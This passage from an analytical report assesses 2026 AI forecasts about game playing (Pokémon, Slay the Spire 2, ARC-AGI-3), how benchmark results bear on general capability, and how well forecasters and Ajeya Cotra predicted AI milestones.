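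Lower prices may settle the budget question before the deadline. At Fable 5.2's prices, the input for a turn like qingze's costs about 1.2 cents, so $600 would cover the input for about 50,000 turns, or fewer once the cost of replies is included. Someone would still have to complete a run at those prices and publish the cost.

On the evidence so far, the forecast has probably come true. A current model can finish a Pokémon game with very little help, and many children probably can't. But someone who thinks most ten-year-olds finish in 30 hours could reasonably disagree.

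The disagreement makes a large difference to how good the forecast looks. A common measure, the *Brier score*, is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Cotra's 80% scores

$$(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$$

if the forecast came true and

$$(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$$

if it didn't. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way.

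A question only about finishing the game is much easier to judge. Metaculus ran one on when Claude would beat Pokémon. According to a participant, forecasters had mostly expected May or June since February, and Claude finished in May.

### Slay the Spire 2

Slay the Spire 2, the subject of Cotra's harder forecast, is a card game in which the player fights through three acts while adding cards to a deck, and has to start again after dying. One attempt, called a run, takes several hundred decisions. The difficulty ranges from Ascension 0 to Ascension 10, where the player has to beat two final bosses in a row. The cards and enemies are random, so luck plays a large part and judging a player's skill requires many runs.

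In August, Cotra judged that AI systems did not yet win as often as a top player. Her main evidence was the Agentic STS project, whose agents used a harness designed for the game and won 6 of 10 runs at Ascension 0 and none of 21 at Ascension 2. These samples are small, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83% at Ascension 0, and as high as about 13% at Ascension 2. Cotra thought that more practice would probably improve the results, but not to the level of a top player. Epoch AI had done better on the first Slay the Spire, though she understood that its result was also far from top human level. She had chosen the sequel because models would have had less information about it to memorise.

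Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 includes a result relevant to learning during play. When models could keep notes in files while playing Slay the Spire, the notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. Anthropic gives only these relative comparisons, not win rates. For example, if Opus 4.8 reached the final act in 5% of runs, Fable 5 reached it in 15%, and either model could still have lost every run.

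Newer results make the August evidence look out of date. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Simon Chen, 2026) introduces SpireClimb, an Epoch AI benchmark based on the two games. The best general models won more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher win rate of up to 35% at Ascension 10 of the sequel, for models that operate the game through its normal screen and controls.

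Another test had a very different result. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (Chen and Xie, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra at Ascension 10 with a harness that described the game in text. The model had no tools or wiki, and kept only a short strategic note and its notes on the last four actions. It reached the final bosses in five of 11 runs but lost all 11.

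A model with a true win rate of 35% would have less than a 1% chance of losing 11 runs in a row. With a win rate of 20%, the chance would be about 9%. The difference between the studies could therefore be partly luck, but the harness probably matters too, since the models in SpireClimb can consult the game's wiki. Chen and Xie also ran Astra with the wiki and a view of the screen, and it lost all eight games. They exclude these games from their statistics because they didn't keep enough records for anyone to check them. They also complain that SpireClimb's published data don't link to logs of individual runs.

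| Player | Conditions | Runs won |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic STS | Ascension 0, harness designed for the game | 6 of 10 |
| Agentic STS | Ascension 2, same project | 0 of 21 |
| Best general models, as cited in *AlphaDefect* | Ascension 10, normal screen and controls | Up to 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ascension 10, text only, no wiki | 0 of 11 |
| People who upload their runs | Ascension 10 | 11–20% |
| AlphaDefect | Ascension 10, trained on the game | 62–77% |

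The best general models may therefore already win more often at Ascension 10 than the players who upload their runs to a website. Those players range across all skill levels, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the models compare with a top player. No source gives a win rate for top players after 50 hours. The closest evidence is from the first game, where 8e9f's *Amber Eye* describes a specially trained program that won 90 of 100 runs at a very high difficulty as "approaching top-level play". But the best players of that game have practised for far more than 50 hours.

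Cotra also didn't specify a difficulty level for the forecast. If general models win over 90% of runs at Ascension 0 in the sequel, they may already be comparable to a top player, whose win rate could be at most 10 percentage points higher. At Ascension 10, the highest difficulty, they are probably still well behind. The highest difficulty is the more sensible choice because it leaves top players room to show their skill, and by that standard the forecast had not come true by late November.

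AlphaDefect shows that an AI system can win often at Ascension 10, but the forecast excludes it because its developers trained it on the game. It also had far more practice than a person gets in 50 hours, which is enough for 50 runs at one run an hour. Its networks learned from 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions per character. A run takes about 800 decisions, so even the lower figure equals about 1.6 million runs.

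The rule against guides is becoming harder to apply. Slay the Spire 2 came out in March 2026, and models trained since then may have advice about it in their training data. In that case, the January wording requires a similarly complicated game that came out later. The forecast doesn't mention giving the model a wiki during play, but doing so defeats much of the purpose of choosing a new game.

Testing the general models directly would be affordable. About 100 runs would measure a win rate to within ten percentage points either way, and Astra's runs in Chen and Xie's text harness cost roughly $19 each, or $1,900 for 100. Comparable human results are harder to get because most top players passed 50 hours of play long ago. A judge could look for recordings of their early runs, but the developers have changed the game since then, so the model would have to play the version in the recordings.

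## What a result says about wider capability

Forecasters use results on a puzzle game mainly to estimate how soon AI systems will manage other things, such as harder games, paid work or AI research. How much they can infer about another task depends on what held the systems back in the game and on how much the task resembles it.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near 0% to well over 50% in just over five months. The table uses ARC Prize's like-for-like measure. The last column gives the odds, which are the score divided by its distance from 100%.

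| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 0.005 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 0.43 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.68 |

A model that understands nothing and one that nearly understands the games can both score as low as 0.50%, so such a score in March was weak evidence that the benchmark would last for years. Later levels carry most of the weight, so a model that matches people on the first level of a six-level game and then gets stuck scores 1/21, or 4.8%, for that game.

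Recordings of play are more informative. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models often knew which action had caused a change but didn't infer a general rule from it. They also mistook a game for another one they knew, or completed a level without learning from their success. A model with any of these problems still has some of the abilities it needs. Another sign of this came before the launch, when Opus 4.6 got a near-perfect score on one game once a harness let it search its own history.

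If many games require the same missing ability, a model that acquires it will improve on all of them at once. Scores then tend to follow an S-shaped curve. On the simplest such curve, the odds grow by the same factor every month. Between March and July they grew about 86-fold, or roughly 3.07 times a month. Continuing at that rate for the next 1.35 months gives

$$0.43 \times 3.07^{1.35} \approx 1.95$$

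which corresponds to a score of 66%. A straight line through the same two scores gives 40%. Astra scored 62.7%, much closer to the curve.

The good fit is partly luck, since it uses three scores from two companies' models and a curve chosen afterwards. A forecaster in March had only the first score and could not estimate a growth rate from it, so the sensible forecast was a wide range of dates, including some within the year.

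Scores on ARC Prize's first benchmark also rose quickly once models began to make progress. According to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, language models first showed promise on it around late 2024, and the best had passed 90% by the end of 2025. Claude progressed more slowly in Pokémon Red, taking more than a year of public attempts to finish the game, with long delays at single obstacles.

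### Whether success carries over to other games

ARC-AGI-3 tests only one kind of unfamiliar game. In a 2026 paper, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argue that AI systems are still poor at unfamiliar games in general. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their prediction of "almost certain failure" for a language model playing a game it has not seen.

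*Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, an article from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, gives reasons why AI systems struggle with unfamiliar games. Programs that learn by trial and error need millions or billions of plays, and then often fail if someone changes the colours or moves objects on the screen. Planning programs, like those for chess and Go, adapt more easily but need a fast, accurate simulation of the game to test possible moves, which most modern video games don't provide.

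Language models need neither, but they have learned mainly from text, not from sequences of game positions and moves. Togelius and colleagues also argue that these models have no good way to build up and refine knowledge over a long game. When they do well at famous games, software made for that game often reads the screen, manages their memory and carries out their moves. Togelius also updated a long-running game benchmark to test language models, and he says in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* that all of them failed.

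People start a new game with years of experience of objects, and designers build games around human abilities and common sense. Popular Science reports that a trial-and-error program needed 37 hours of play, while people usually work out a new game in ten hours or less. The gap in hours is smaller than the gap in key presses that Dubey and colleagues found, because the program pressed about 30 keys a second.

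Togelius and colleagues propose a challenge that they say "we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting". An AI system would have to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without earlier training on them, after only as much playing time as a person needs. NYU Tandon puts that time at perhaps tens of hours for a skilled player.

The test covers far more of what people play than ARC-AGI-3 does, but an organiser would have to settle several details. Popular games attract guides, which end up in training data, so the list should contain only games released after the model's training ended. Some games have no ending, and in others winning depends on the opponents. Requiring success on all 100 games would also be very strict. A system with a 99% chance on each game, independently of the others, would pass all of them only 37% of the time. Few people could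 pass either, since someone who is good at puzzles may be bad at shooters. A fairer score would be the share of games in which the system does at least as well as the median player.

AI GameStore is the closest to this test. Ying and colleagues took its games from the same stores, but it uses two-minute remakes. The models of early 2026 scored below 10% of the human median on it, which supports Togelius's argument for that period.

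Astra's results contradict the prediction of almost certain failure, at least for turn-based puzzles. The scored games were private, and Astra received no advice about them. The rules it wrote down as it played also weaken the claim that language models can't build up knowledge, although ARC-AGI-3 games last minutes rather than tens of hours. The results don't settle whether training on text alone is enough. If OpenAI also trained Astra on interactive tasks, its success would fit Togelius's explanation of why earlier models failed.

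Astra is neither a trial-and-error learner nor a planning program, so the results do not affect the points about those systems. The results also do not cover games with fast action, three-dimensional worlds, other players or loosely defined goals. General models have since won some runs of Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game, but in some tests they could consult its wiki.

Google DeepMind appears to be seriously attempting general game playing, so the claim that nobody is doing so looks too strong. The company says it is working with game studios to build a growing portfolio of games for its SIMA agents, which play in 3D worlds (Google DeepMind, 2026). According to Popular Science, SIMA 2, announced in 2025, could already play some games that DeepMind had not specifically trained it on. But none of this shows that an agent can learn a popular new game as quickly as a person does.

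Success on new puzzles doesn't guarantee success on old games either. In August 2026, *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* reported that frontier models each played ten games of Connect Four against a program that searches ahead, and won none. They lost after an average of 10.3 of their own moves, whereas each side makes at least 20 under perfect play. Connect Four is a well-known children's game, so unfamiliarity can't explain the losses. But many people might lose to the program too, so the result doesn't show that the models play worse than people.

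Earlier in the year, *Playing With AI* (2026) tested models on Zork, a text adventure from 1977. The models completed about 10% of the game on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 20%. Zork has no graphics, so poor vision didn't cause the low scores. The models often repeated commands that had already failed. Both studies came out before Astra, so they are stronger evidence that ability varies between games than they are evidence of what current models can do.

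According to NYU Tandon, Togelius and colleagues argue that a system that can't handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world. They say AI succeeds at programming because programming is a kind of game, with clear rules, quick feedback and plenty of training data.

That explanation is less convincing for research, where the goal is often vague and feedback can take months. In November, Togelius (2026) wrote in *Advice for young researchers* that AI agents had become "in some senses, superhuman" at coding and maths. He says that in his own field, an agent can turn an idea into a fairly solid but boring paper. He doesn't withdraw the argument about games, and the two positions are compatible. But if a system can do useful research and still fail at a new video game, that failure is weak evidence about the work it can do.

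### Why a full score is not proof of general intelligence

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. It has kept to this position since Astra scored 99.9%, calling the result meaningful progress towards generalisation without claiming that Astra is AGI.

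Its main reason is that the games are deterministic and closed-ended. In a deterministic game, the same move in the same position always has the same result, so a player can often learn a rule from one experiment. In Slay the Spire 2, chance can make a good decision lose or a bad one win, so players need many attempts to learn which decisions are good. In a closed-ended game, the designer has fixed the goal, although ARC-AGI-3 players have to discover it, and the software detects when the player reaches it. By contrast, someone whose job is to improve a product must first decide what would count as an improvement.

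Failure supports a stronger conclusion. Push to Talk quotes the view that people can be very confident AGI does not exist while the benchmark remains unsolved. The difference follows from Bayes' rule. Let *G* mean that a system is generally intelligent. The probability of *G* after a pass is

$$P(G \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(\text{pass} \mid G)\,P(G) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

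Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5% probability that a system is generally intelligent (*G*) and thinks such a system would pass 99% of the time. If a narrower system would pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability of *G* to 34%. If a narrower system would pass 60% of the time, a pass raises it to only 8%. A failure lowers it to about 0.1% or less in both cases.

The 99% figure depends on the test giving a capable system a fair chance. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Astra scored only 62.7% with that harness, but it solved almost all of the benchmark with its developer's memory features. A forecaster who considers those features part of the system can't use the lower score to rule out AGI.

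ARC Prize is exploring how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. The results would be closer to what many forecasters want to know, but they would be harder to compare with human performance, because very few people can improve a frontier model, whereas ARC Prize could recruit members of the public for its puzzles.

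### How forecasters did on Claude and Pokémon

Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) opened in March 2025. An early copy of the page shows five forecasters with a median date of 13 July 2025. Half of their combined probability lay between 12 June and 4 September, and 95.1% lay before the end of the year. Claude finished in May 2026, about ten months after the median. The forecast that it would finish by the end of 2025 therefore has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible.

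The group later corrected its mistake. Another copy of the Metaculus page shows eight forecasters and an estimate later than 31 December 2025, the last date the question covered.

Forecasts on the 2026 version of the question were much better and had pointed to May or June since February. In the comments on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, one participant took some of the blame for the 2025 error because he had regularly given other forecasters his impressions of Claude's progress. Five forecasters who rely on the same informant provide much less information than five independent ones. By 2026 the forecasters also had a year of livestreams to learn from.

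Forecasts about one company's model can also differ greatly from forecasts about AI in general. In April 2025, traders on the Manifold question *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* put the chance at 41%. The question resolved as "yes" that June, after Gemini finished Pokémon Blue with a more helpful harness. People who expected an AI system to finish a Pokémon game by the summer of 2025 were right, but Claude took almost a year longer.

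The Metaculus forecasters expected success too soon, whereas the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected the Atari milestone years too late. These cases don't justify shifting all forecasts about games earlier or all of them later.

### What Cotra infers from her ten forecasts

Cotra drew a broader conclusion from all ten of her forecasts for 2026. The table shows her 13 August assessment, published on Planned Obsolescence.

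| Area | Task she gave 80% | Task she gave 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon: achieved | Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
| Logistics | Child's birthday party: unclear | Wedding with 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film: close | Festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not yet |
| Game design | Simple visual novel: probably achieved | Excellent text game or visual novel: not yet |
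| Mathematics | Hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: achieved | Paper for a top journal or conference: ambiguous |

She judged mathematics to be well ahead of her expectations, games and game design a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, so the progress she expected in a year would take eight to nine months.

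This is an impression rather than a calculation, because her forecasts gave probabilities for the end of the year, not expected dates. The number of successes would not show that she had been too cautious. Her probabilities implied about four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder ones by December, and the August results are consistent with that. Even success on all five easier tasks and at least two harder ones would have about a 9% chance under her probabilities if the tasks were independent. The chance would be higher in practice, because faster AI progress makes all the tasks more likely to succeed together.

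Her January post also included forecasts about much more extreme events. One was about a point close to what she now calls *parity*, when the leading AI company would be better off firing all its human technical staff than giving up its AI agents. The smaller milestones came early, but she doesn't think she should mechanically raise her probabilities for the extreme events in response. Her reasons are that she chose the smaller milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI systems, and that people whose views she respects told her in January that her forecasts were probably somewhat too bullish.

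The first reason is sound as a warning against treating the ten tasks as a fair sample of all work. A developer can train a model repeatedly on a task with a clear test of success, which is much harder to do for judgement about a wedding. Her results fit this explanation, since the area furthest ahead was mathematics, where proof software can often check the answer.

But Cotra already knew how she had chosen the tasks when she gave them 80% and 20%. The tasks were easy to specify, which explains why AI systems did well on them but not why they did better than she expected, unless she had underestimated how much clear goals help. If she had, she should mainly expect faster progress on other tasks with clear goals. AI research includes many of these, such as making a program run faster, but it also requires deciding which ideas are worth pursuing. The early milestones therefore justify some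 increase in the probability of parity, but less than the 30% to 50% figure might suggest.

Her second reason supports caution about her original probabilities, but the faster progress since January is some evidence against the people who thought them too bullish. Cotra still thinks an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI, could begin in 2026.
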